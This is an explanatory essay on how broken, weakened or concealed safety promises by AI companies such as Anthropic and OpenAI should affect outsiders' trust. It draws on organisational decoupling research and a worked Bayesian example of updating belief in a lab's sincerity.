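# How ethical lapses affect the credibility of AI labs' safety commitments

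## What have AI labs promised, and what counts as a lapse?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Some of the people who run them think the technology could do enormous harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Since 2023 the labs have promised, mostly without being legally required to, to test their models for dangerous abilities, hold back models they cannot make safe and tell the truth about what they find. Some labs have since broken or rewritten such promises, and some have behaved badly in ways that have little to do with safety. Each episode gives outsiders a reason to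 question the promises that still stand, but whether it is a good reason depends on exactly what the lab promised and what it did.

### Why labs make promises at all

Customers can try a lab's products but cannot watch its safety tests or read its internal warnings, and governments can see not much more. When sixteen companies signed a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" to assess the risks of the most advanced models (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). A public promise partly makes up for this by giving outsiders a standard to hold the lab to, although they often cannot see whether the lab is meeting it.

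Safety promises help labs recruit. The State of AI, a website on the industry, reports that a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Coxon has since resigned, though he called the safety work there sincere and said that competition makes it hard to protect. The promises also matter to customers and investors. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand and expects that a failure could cost investors through legal liability or lost trust among business customers. The promises' commercial value makes critics suspicious of them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

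The benefit to labs in their dealings with governments is harder to document, but a legislature has less reason to write rules for companies that already seem to follow good ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a public pledge can make a company that has changed nothing appear to be taking serious action. However, legislators in California, New York and the European Union have also built on the labs' own policies when writing rules, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

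A lab can be sincere in making a safety promise that also serves its own interests. If it profits from a reputation for safety, it has a reason to protect that reputation, but also a reason to promise more than it means to deliver as long as nobody can check.

### The main kinds of promise

The most detailed promises are safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards labs will apply if their models have dangerous capabilities. A lab sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and names the safeguard it must have in place before going further with a model that crosses the threshold. If a model crosses it without the safeguard in place, the lab must take a step it specified in advance, which in the strictest frameworks is to stop until the safeguard is ready.

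Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic promises at least its AI Safety Level 3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These protections include automatic filters, limits on who may use certain functions, and security controls. Labs revise their frameworks often. Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and by July the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

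AI labs have also made promises to governments. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight points in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. On safety, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learn about risks with one another and with governments. On security, they promised to guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned, which a thief could copy) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. On public trust, they promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report on what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate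 change. None of the eight points is a promise to withhold a model that does badly in its tests, although the White House's introduction mentions a duty to make products safe before release.

The commitments were also narrow in scope. In July 2023, those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best, including GPT-4, so a company behind its rivals could release a new model that those commitments didn't cover. In September, the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most advanced model, as Wang and colleagues record. Nobody built a mechanism for checking compliance. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

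The commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 go further on the central point. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The sixteen signatories included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government and others "as appropriate". Yoshua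 Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who led an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge to halt dangerous models and said regulation would have to accompany it.

Pledges of resources are easier to check, at least when they contain a number. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The Seoul signatories promised only "sufficient resources" for carrying out their frameworks, and an outsider can hardly show that a given sum is insufficient. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. They think this would burden the company relatively little and make it noticeably more accountable.

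AI labs have also promised to be open about their safety work. In the sixth White House commitment, companies agreed to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, including its safety tests, though they may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2025). Since February 2026, Anthropic has also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it decided to go ahead with its models. Most of these documents give only the lab's own account of its conduct.

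Statements to investors are a partial exception, because a company can face legal liability for what it tells them. Anthropic warned in the October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the company may become less able to measure how well its models' behaviour matches what it intends. Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before going public. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was playing the danger down quite a lot in the same document. Both could be right, because a disclosure can be startling by the standards of finance and still understate what the company's own researchers believe.

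Finally, some labs promise that people other than ordinary shareholders will have final authority. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the same prospectus, provides the most detailed public example. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated purpose. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the board. But the seven co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz reads this as meaning that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, protection of the mission depends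 more on the founders' and employees' intentions than the trust's name suggests.

### Commitment, credibility and trust

A safety commitment is a public statement by a lab that it will do something, or refrain from something, to limit harm from its AI. This definition excludes hopes and targets. For example, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable". The company concedes that missing them would reflect poorly on it, but states that they are not hard commitments. Missing one would be a disappointment, and possibly evidence of something worse, but it would not break a promise.

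A commitment's credibility is the probability an informed outsider should assign to the lab keeping it when doing so puts the lab at a disadvantage. Any lab will run a safety test that takes an afternoon, but keeping a commitment is harder when the test has gone badly, the safeguard needs another three months and a competitor is about to release. Credibility therefore depends on evidence, and it can differ between promises made by the same company.

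Trust is an attitude toward a lab, and it can differ from the credibility of the lab's promises. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, 1995) gives the standard definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what others do, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Users may trust a lab because its chatbot is pleasant, which is no evidence about how the lab will treat a dangerous model. A person who thoroughly distrusts a lab may still believe one of its promises if, for example, a court would punish the lab for breaking it.

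Mayer, Davis and Schoorman distinguished three grounds for trust. Ability is relevant skill. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable, such as keeping one's word. A lab can fail on any one of these alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, has argued that the highest standards of security for model weights are not currently possible. If a lab had promised such security in good faith, it would break its promise because it lacked the ability, and the failure would reveal little about its honesty.

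### Five kinds of lapse

A lapse is conduct that falls short of a lab's stated values, whether or not it breaks a specific commitment. Suppose a lab has promised to give outside testers two weeks with every new model before release. It could fall short in at least five ways.

1. An open breach: the lab releases a model after three days of testing and makes no secret of it.
2. A concealed breach: it releases the model after three days and lets the public believe that the testers had their two weeks.
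3. An announced weakening: before the release it publishes a new policy, with reasons, that cuts the period to three days.
4. An unannounced weakening: it changes the number on its website and leaves readers to find out for themselves.
5. Misconduct unrelated to safety: the testers get their full two weeks, and meanwhile the lab cheats a supplier.

Outsiders learn of concealed breaches only through leaks, lawsuits or investigations, so the known cases are probably an undercount. But a lack of public evidence that a lab kept a commitment does not prove that it broke it. The White House signatories promised public reports under only one of their eight commitments, and Wang and colleagues accept that a company may be keeping the others without publishing any proof. Calling an announced weakening a lapse means only that the lab has retreated from a standard it set for itself, possibly with good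 reason.

### Changed promises and broken ones

When a lab breaks a promise that is still in force, people relying on that promise are wrong about what the lab is doing. If the lab instead changes the promise openly and in good time, employees can resign, customers can go elsewhere, and legislators can step in. They know what the lab is now committed to, although they have also learned that its promises may not last.

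There is a reasonable case for treating an announced change to a promise like a broken promise. In ordinary life, only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Someone who has borrowed a car until Friday can't extend the loan to Sunday just by sending a message. But the labs made their promises to the public at large, which has no means of granting or refusing a release, and they often reserved a right to revise. The Seoul signatories stated that their approaches "may evolve" and undertook to explain any changes publicly. That clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the text, including the fourth, which contains the pledge not to develop or deploy an intolerably dangerous model. A company that dropped the pledge and published its reasons could claim to have followed the procedure. A critic could answer that the clause allowed companies to refine their methods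 but not to abandon the aim of the pledge.

Similar arguments arise over the White House commitments. The companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but neither the companies nor the White House settled whether a California or European law would count. Much of the wording is also too vague to resolve a dispute. For example, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and a lab that dissolved one such team while enlarging another could plausibly claim it had kept that promise.

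The sharpest disagreements concern the difference between what a lab wrote and what it let people believe. From the start, Anthropic's framework included a footnote that allowed the company to loosen its safeguards if a competitor behaved recklessly enough. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge to pause and failed to correct it. People who relied on that impression think Anthropic broke a promise, while those who go by the footnote think it changed one at most.

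Even a well-publicised change reaches only part of the audience. In September 2026 Anthropic defended its safety record against a departing researcher's charge that it was "gambling with our lives", citing its Responsible Scaling Policy among other things. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* said the policy sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That description fits the early versions better than the one then in force, because seven months earlier Anthropic had removed the pledge to pause.

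## Why do organisations say one thing and do another?

The people who train and release a lab's models may not work as its safety framework describes. Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does or achieves. They have described such gaps in schools, hospitals, mining companies and government agencies, and most of their explanations do not require anyone to lie. Finding a gap does not settle how much to believe a lab's next promise, because deceit, confusion and a badly chosen test can each produce one, and each should affect trust differently.

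### Rules adopted for legitimacy

The theory starts with Meyer and Rowan (1977), who asked in *Institutionalized Organizations* why organisations kept adding to their formal structure. Researchers who looked closely kept finding that people broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate much. Scholars had assumed that organisations write rules, create departments and draw up plans because these help to coordinate complicated work, but that could not explain why they kept adding more.

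Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations say one thing and do another to gain legitimacy. People come to expect a responsible organisation of a given kind to have certain things, such as a personnel office or a safety department. Having them helps an organisation win support from investors, courts, governments and its own staff, whether or not they improve the work, and an organisation without them looks negligent. One of their examples is that companies need No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. Another is that economic forecasts nobody reads or believes can still be useful after a plan fails, because managers can point to them as proof that they were careful. An AI lab could use a thick safety report in the same way after an accident.

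Rules adopted to satisfy outsiders often get in the way of the work. They are general, while the work is full of special cases, and different audiences demand rules that conflict. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations usually keep the rules but separate them from the work, because rejecting the rules would lose them outside support and admitting that the rules don't fit would destroy the legitimacy they sought. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid checking on them. They also state goals vaguely and play down data on results, so that hospitals, for example, speak of treating patients rather than curing them. Inspection becomes a formality. Boards and accrediting agencies go along with this because they find it more comfortable to accept credentials at face value than to look inside.

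Meyer and Rowan were not accusing organisations of fraud. They thought that displays of good faith could bind people to make things work behind the scenes, and might even be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. They also expected the gap between words and practice to depend on how easily outsiders can judge the results. A buyer can inspect a car, so a car maker has to build a good one, but hardly anyone can inspect what a school has produced. Customers can judge an AI lab's products but not its safety work, so on this theory a lab would manage its products tightly and its safety rules loosely.

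The theory also predicts that organisations in the same industry will have similar formal structures but quite different practices. If Meyer and Rowan are right, the resemblance between AI companies' safety frameworks is poor evidence that the companies test their models equally well. However, their article supported the theory with argument and examples, and ended by proposing studies that might test it.

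### Policies carried out to no effect

Policy-practice decoupling occurs when an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. For example, a lab might promise to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, then release a model in a busy month with half the tests undone. Anyone with access to the lab's records could confirm in an afternoon that the tests were incomplete.

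*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argued that researchers had concentrated on this kind of gap and missed a more common and more damaging one, means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out a policy but doesn't achieve the policy's purpose. Organisations were increasingly doing what their policies required, because they were under growing pressure to be transparent and outsiders had come to see an unimplemented policy as a moral failure. But what they did might not serve the policy's purpose. For example, a lab might run every promised test on every model and publish the scores, but the tests might be exam questions about virology. Such questions don't measure the real danger, which is that the model could talk a novice through a failed experiment, so the lab's safety report could be entirely true even if the model was dangerous.

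*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) summarises the conditions under which Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling: outcomes are hard to measure, people inside the organisation champion a cause that comes from outside it, and the organisation answers to several audiences with different standards. All three conditions hold at AI labs. Bromley and Powell also predicted that such an organisation would grow more complex, divert resources from its core goals to monitoring, and reform itself perpetually. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its framework are consistent with perpetual reform, but also with what a careful company would do in a field that changes every month, and the number of versions can't show which explanation is right.

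Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argued that stricter enforcement, the obvious response to skipped tests, can widen the means-ends gap. A field is opaque when observers have trouble seeing what firms do, linking it to results, and measuring those results. Wijen's main example was the voluntary labels that certify coffee, fish or timber as responsibly produced. In an opaque field, a firm can easily pretend to comply, and a willing firm may not know how to. The people who run the label respond with detailed uniform rules, rewards, audits and prescribed best practices, and more firms then comply. But the underlying problem has many interacting causes and differs from place to place, so a uniform rule fits some cases badly and prevents people who understand their own case from trying something better.

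Fairtrade's ban on child labour illustrates the argument. Wijen quotes a report by critics of Fairtrade in which small farmers said that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income and so make its children less likely to go to school. A farm could therefore pass inspection and leave those children worse off.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a regulator responds to skipped tests by making every lab run the same fifty tests and fining any lab that misses one. Labs would rarely skip tests, but they would also have a reason to build their safety teams around those fifty. A researcher who suspected a danger that the tests don't cover would have to find time outside that work to investigate it.

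Wijen suggested some ways to soften the trade-off. Rule-makers can think through a rule's side effects before fixing it, and they can combine a few universal principles with variants for different settings. They can also select and train members who share the goal, so that fewer rules are necessary. That last remedy is awkward for AI, since outsiders want rules partly because they aren't sure that the labs share the goal. The case for the trade-off is conceptual, and the studies of sustainability labels that Wijen cites have mixed findings on whether the labels do any good. Wijen also limits the trade-off to opaque fields. Drug tests in sport can be strict without harming fair play, since everyone understands what they measure. If researchers learned to measure dangerous abilities in AI models more directly, strict testing rules would be less likely to undermine the goal they serve.

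Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, objected to calling both gaps "decoupling". A firm that only pretends to follow a policy loses legitimacy when people find out, whereas a firm whose honest efforts don't work has a technical problem and needs better methods. They mostly wanted to keep two traditions in sociology apart, but the distinction is useful for judging labs. Skipped tests are evidence about whether a lab keeps its word. If a lab faithfully runs useless tests, its commitment is credible but protects nobody. The distinction no longer holds if the lab's staff know that a test is useless and its leaders go on citing the results as reassurance.

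### Faking it and muddling through

Firms that don't carry out their policies differ in their reasons. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational firms in seven industries. They matched the firms in groups of two or three, each with at least one firm that carried out its social responsibility policies and at least one that did so patchily or hardly at all. Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union representatives. The firms' formal commitments were similar. All 17 had published ethical codes and reported on their social performance, and 16 had joined the United Nations Global Compact, a set of principles whose members monitor their own compliance. The one that hadn't joined was among the best at carrying out its policies.

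Crilly and colleagues then looked for combinations of conditions that separated the firms. They scored each industry on how easily its firms could hide what they did and on how much outsiders agreed about what they wanted. They scored each firm on how much its executives agreed about its responsibilities and on whether they saw social responsibility mainly as a source of business or a way to reduce risk.

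Three firms professed social policies that they did not put into practice. They could conceal a lot, and their executives saw the policies mainly as protection against risk. Their social policy staff worked in communications or corporate relations. An executive at one firm said it had won awards for its reputation but needed to change its behaviour.

Another three firms were muddling through. Outsiders wanted different things from them, their executives disagreed about the aim, and regional or product managers each worked out a local answer. Headquarters had not set out to deceive anyone and sometimes didn't know what was happening. An environmental campaigner who had visited one firm's factories in China said even its head office lacked information about conditions there.

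The chance to hide did not by itself make firms cheat. Two food companies in the sample had the same opportunity, but one faked its policies and the other carried them out. Executives at the honest company expected to gain from close relations with suppliers, communities and campaign groups. When outsiders can't tell good firms from bad ones, they are wary of both, so a good firm benefits from letting them see how it operates. Other firms implemented their policies because their managers already agreed on what the company owed society.

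The researchers chose a small sample for its contrasts and inferred intent largely from interviews. The two routes to decoupling also accounted for only about 58% of it on the method's own measure. Still, the study shows that a broken policy is weak evidence of bad faith until one knows how the organisation works. In an AI lab, a product team might release a model without the safety team's knowledge while the chief executive sincerely assures a legislature that the lab tests everything. That sincerity does not help anyone harmed by the model. But a lab that broke its policy through confusion can fix its procedures once somebody points out the gap, and it has no scheme to protect. If the lab instead disputes the evidence or restricts access to it, confusion becomes a less likely explanation.

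### Can empty talk become real?

Some scholars think critics are too hard on organisations that say more than they do. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson treated inconsistency as a way of coping with demands that cannot all be met together. An organisation can meet some of them with talk, some with decisions and others with action. If it were consistent, it would have to pick one group and abandon the rest, and might not survive. AI labs face such conflicting demands. Investors want growth, customers want better models soon, and governments and many employees want caution.

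Brunsson's argument persuasively explains why organisations say one thing and do another, and it makes the behaviour seem somewhat less blameworthy, but it gives outsiders no reason to believe what organisations say. Brunsson held that talk can compensate for action, so that strong words in one direction make it easier to act in the other. A lab that had just given an impressive speech about caution might then find it easier to release a model early.

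Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen were more hopeful in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), where CSR stands for corporate social responsibility. They argued that when managers describe the company they would like to run, the description can change the company they have. Haack and Schoeneborn agree and explain how this happens. Managers make a public promise, often after someone has accused the firm of neglecting its policies. Critics and employees can then challenge them if they break it. The managers become "morally entrapped" and start to keep a promise they had not intended to act on. On this account, decoupling can be a stage on the way to compliance, and Haack and Schoeneborn fault Wijen for treating it as a fixed condition.

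András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes how a government agency in a post-communist country came to follow a policy it had adopted for show. Under outside pressure, the agency's leaders adopted a formal budgeting policy but went on making decisions in the old way. To make the policy look real, however, they had to hire people with the right training. These recruits believed in the policy and put it into practice as they gained numbers and influence. AI labs might change in a similar way, since they recruit partly on their reputation for safety, and some of the people they hire will want them to live up to it. Crilly and colleagues found a possible example of this change among the banks they studied. One bank had adopted its policy later than the other firms and was carrying it out poorly when they visited, but later ratings suggested that it had improved.

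Comparing an organisation's words with its practice once can't show whether it is trying to live up to those words or only trying to look good. Repeating the comparison later gives better evidence. If the organisation's promise is improving its practice, the second comparison should find more tests completed, or a larger safety staff, against the same promise. The gap can also close because the organisation lowers the promise, and a reader who compares only the latest policy with the latest practice will miss that.

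How an organisation describes itself is also informative, because one that holds an aspiration can admit it hasn't reached it, while one keeping up a facade has to describe the ideal as though it already existed. Internal practices provide further evidence. Crilly and colleagues looked at whether firms set measurable social targets, whether managers' appraisals depended on them, and whether social policy affected strategy and daily operations. For a lab, one could ask whether a safety finding has ever changed a release date, and whether the manager who accepted the delay lost a bonus because of it.

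The hopeful view that practice eventually catches up with policy is less convincing for AI labs. An organisation can take years to put a budgeting policy into practice without doing much harm, but a lab that releases a major model every few months would make many dangerous decisions in that time.

### Inside technology companies

In 2022 and 2023, before most labs had safety frameworks, researchers used these ideas to study people at technology companies whose job was to make AI products more ethical. Their work mostly concerned fairness, transparency, privacy and misinformation rather than catastrophic risks.

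Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of them machine-learning staff from outside AI ethics. Most co-workers were friendly to the ethics staff, but they had products to launch. Product managers controlled time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review when the model was already trained and the deadline was close. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Companies also rewarded staff for hitting numerical targets, such as user growth, and ethics staff struggled to express their work in numbers. One intern's team had to show that leaving a feature alone would cost the company more than restricting it, and the intern never saw strong enough evidence to show this. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in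 three months.

The ethics staff had no formal authority, so they depended on persuasion and took personal risks when they pressed a point. One man left his company because he expected to be the one who had to sound the alarm about a launch, and saw nothing to protect him if he did. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company.

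For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight American companies between February and July 2023. Some teams had made their methods routine, with standard documents, defined steps before a release and reusable software tools, but these practices often failed to change the products. One interviewee described a team that had managers, engineers and designers but no product of its own, so it had to look for products to work on. Ethics staff had the most success when they could argue that a change would satisfy a regulator or improve quality. Ahlawat and colleagues called the result "minimum viable ethics" because it left out whatever could not be defended on those grounds. It could easily leave out a rare but catastrophic danger, since a model that could help a terrorist might still do very well on every measure customers care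 about.

Both studies rely mainly on the accounts of ethics staff, who know more about which arguments they lost than about why they lost them. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. It isn't clear whether those who declined had better or worse experiences than those who took part. Neither study examined testing of frontier models for dangerous abilities. Since then, many labs have tied releases to safety thresholds, at least on paper, which would give safety staff some of the formal backing these interviewees lacked.

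*Doing versus saying* (2024) found that few large global firms had put responsible-AI practices into extensive use. Social pressure led companies to design such practices but did less to make companies carry them out, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. Competitive pressure did more to get the practices carried out than to get them designed. Competition can encourage firms to cut corners, but it probably had this effect because many responsible-AI practices, such as checking data for errors, also make a product better. The finding should not be extended to safeguards that delay a launch and that customers never notice.

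### When to expect a gap

Vague goals make a gap between words and actions more likely, because nobody can show that the organisation has missed them. They also encourage confusion, since each department can interpret them differently. The Seoul promise of "sufficient resources" has both weaknesses.

A gap between what an organisation says and what it does also lasts longer when outcomes are hard to see. If a factory's safety rules fail, workers get hurt and someone counts the injuries. The disasters that AI safety frameworks aim to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a lab with worthless safeguards may have the same clean record for years as a lab with excellent ones. Near misses would reveal the difference sooner, but labs learn of most near misses first and can often decide whether to report them.

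Self-assessment makes this worse because it lets an organisation get credit for a policy before anyone has checked it. Crilly and colleagues asked outsiders to rate firms they knew, then compared their ratings with those of an agency that had better data. The outsiders consistently overrated banks and food companies. They explained their ratings partly by pointing to schemes such as the Global Compact, whose members monitor themselves. Companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also judged their own compliance at first. AI labs still largely assess themselves, so readers of their safety reports are in much the same position as those outsiders.

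A final condition, identified in the interviews at technology companies, is a safety staff that can advise but cannot stop a launch. When a deadline approaches, such a team gets its way only if someone more powerful takes its side. An organisation chart will not show who can stop a launch, because a team may have a grand title but no authority, and an executive can hold a veto without running a team. It is more useful to ask who can block a release, who can overrule that person, and whether either has ever done so.

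These conditions make a gap between what an organisation says and does more likely, but they do not prove that one exists. The honest food company could have hidden its conduct as easily as its rival, but it followed its policies because its managers believed they had something to gain from doing so. A lab whose leaders see safety the same way may honour its promises even if they are vague and nobody checks them. Outsiders would have little way of knowing that it had done so, and little warning if its leaders changed their minds.

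## When should a lapse lower belief in a safety promise?

Outsiders cannot see whether a lab's leaders mean what they promise, so they have to judge from what the lab does. A lapse is evidence of insincerity to the extent that an insincere lab would commit it more often than a sincere one. If both would commit it equally often, it is not evidence of insincerity, however much harm it causes.

### A lapse as evidence

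Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment from three numbers: the probability someone gave to a claim before seeing the new evidence (the prior), the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, and the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

In a hypothetical case, an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a lab is sincere, meaning that its leaders intended to keep their safety promises when they made them. An insincere lab made its promises for show. The lab then misses a deadline for publishing a safety report. Honest organisations also run late, so the observer thinks a sincere lab would have a 30% chance of missing the deadline and an insincere lab a 50% chance.

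Now imagine 1,000 labs like this one. Of the 600 sincere labs, 180 miss the deadline, and of the 400 insincere labs, 200 do. That makes 380 late labs, of which 180, or about 47%, are sincere. The observer's belief that this lab is sincere should therefore fall from 60% to 47%. In symbols, where P means "the probability of" and the upright bar means "given":

P(sincere | lapse) = P(lapse | sincere) × P(sincere) ÷ [P(lapse | sincere) × P(sincere) + P(lapse | insincere) × P(insincere)]

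The same sum gives very different answers for two other lapses, each starting again from 60%.

| Lapse | Probability from a sincere lab | Probability from an insincere lab | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed report deadline | 0.3 | 0.5 | 47% |
| Concealed breach | 0.02 | 0.2 | 13% |
| Openly announced weakening, forced by rivals | 0.5 | 0.6 | 56% |

In this example, most insincere labs never conceal a breach, but they are ten times as likely to do so as sincere labs, so discovering a concealed breach damages a lab's credibility. Labs announce a weakening of their commitments far more often, but this barely changes the observer's belief because sincere labs do it almost as often as insincere ones.

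Small lapses can add up. Four or five missed deadlines would lower belief about as much as one concealed breach if each was independent evidence. If one understaffed team caused them all, the later ones would add little evidence beyond the first.

Even years without a known breach are only weak evidence of a lab's good faith. If no concealed breach comes to light, belief in the lab's sincerity should rise from 60% to only about 65%, because 80% of insincere labs would also have had no breach exposed. The rise is smaller if more breaches stay hidden. One proven deception, by contrast, is strong evidence against the lab's sincerity.

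People can accept this arithmetic and still disagree because they start from different priors. After a concealed breach, someone who was 90% sure of the lab's sincerity should drop to about 47%, and someone who was 20% sure should drop to about 2%. Many people start low. In a June 2026 survey published by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That figure is a share of people, not anyone's prior, but it suggests that many readers will already doubt the next safety report.

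They can also disagree about what a sincere lab would do. A critic might think a sincere lab would keep its promise despite competition from rivals nine times out of ten. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 in the last row of the table lowers belief to 20%. If an investigation found that a product team had hidden a breach from the lab's leaders, the observer might raise the first figure for a concealed breach from 0.02 to 0.1, and belief would then fall only to 43%. Much of the argument over any lapse is about these numbers, and the best way to improve them is to find out how the lapse happened.

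### Character and circumstance

A sincere lab can still break its safety promises under pressure, so their credibility depends on both the lab's intentions and the pressure it faces.

Suppose that sincere labs keep a promise that is hard to keep 90% of the time, and insincere ones keep it 10% of the time, perhaps because they fear bad publicity. If a lab has a 60% chance of being sincere, its promise has a credibility of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. If competition then grows fiercer and sincere labs keep such promises only 40% of the time, credibility drops to 28%, although no lab's character has changed. Even proof that the lab is sincere would then raise credibility only to 40%.

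This changes the interpretation of the announced weakening in the table, which hardly affects belief in the lab's sincerity but may be the first clear sign of how strong the competition is. If the observer concludes from it that sincere labs now keep burdensome promises only 40% of the time, the credibility of the lab's remaining promises falls from 58% to about 27%. A concealed breach with no change in competition would lower it to about 20%. Although the two lapses do comparable damage to the remaining promises, a change of leadership might repair the damage from the concealed breach but would do little about the competition.

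If a lab's retreat shows that competition is putting all labs under heavy pressure, an observer should also have less faith in similar promises from labs that have not yet retreated. Outside conditions can also make a promise more credible. In the original example, a law that made insincere labs keep a promise 70% of the time instead of 10% would raise credibility from 58% to 82%, even though the labs would be no more honest.

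An insincere lab has good reason to blame its rivals, so that explanation should not be enough by itself. Outsiders can check whether a rival released something dangerous or dropped a safeguard first. They can also check whether the lab has kept promises that are expensive but give rivals no advantage, such as paying for outside research. A lab that has abandoned those promises too can't easily blame competition.

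People often overlook circumstances when they judge one another, a habit psychologists call the correspondence bias. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba. Even students who were told that the writer had been assigned a side tended to think that people who wrote pro-Castro essays favoured Castro more than people who wrote anti-Castro ones. Readers who make the same mistake about AI labs will think too badly of the people who broke a promise under pressure, and will expect too much from whoever replaces them.

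### Why one lie outweighs one mistake

In 1979, Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed an explanation for why a single bad act can ruin a reputation for honesty, while a single failure seldom ruins a reputation for skill. They suggested that people make assumptions about how each type of person can behave. A very dishonest person can act honestly when it benefits them, but a very honest person rarely does anything very dishonest. The reverse is true of ability, since a brilliant chess player can lose through carelessness, but a poor one can't play brilliantly by trying. A seriously dishonest act is therefore stronger evidence about someone's honesty than an honest act is, and a great success is stronger evidence about their skill than a failure.

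*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments by Reeder and colleagues in which participants thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly, even for a reward. Participants also thought a very intelligent person could pass for a very unintelligent one, but doubted the reverse. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found much the same pattern in 1987 with people described simply as honest, dishonest, intelligent or stupid. They argue that people give more weight to whatever best separates one type of person from another, which is usually bad acts for morality and good performances for ability.

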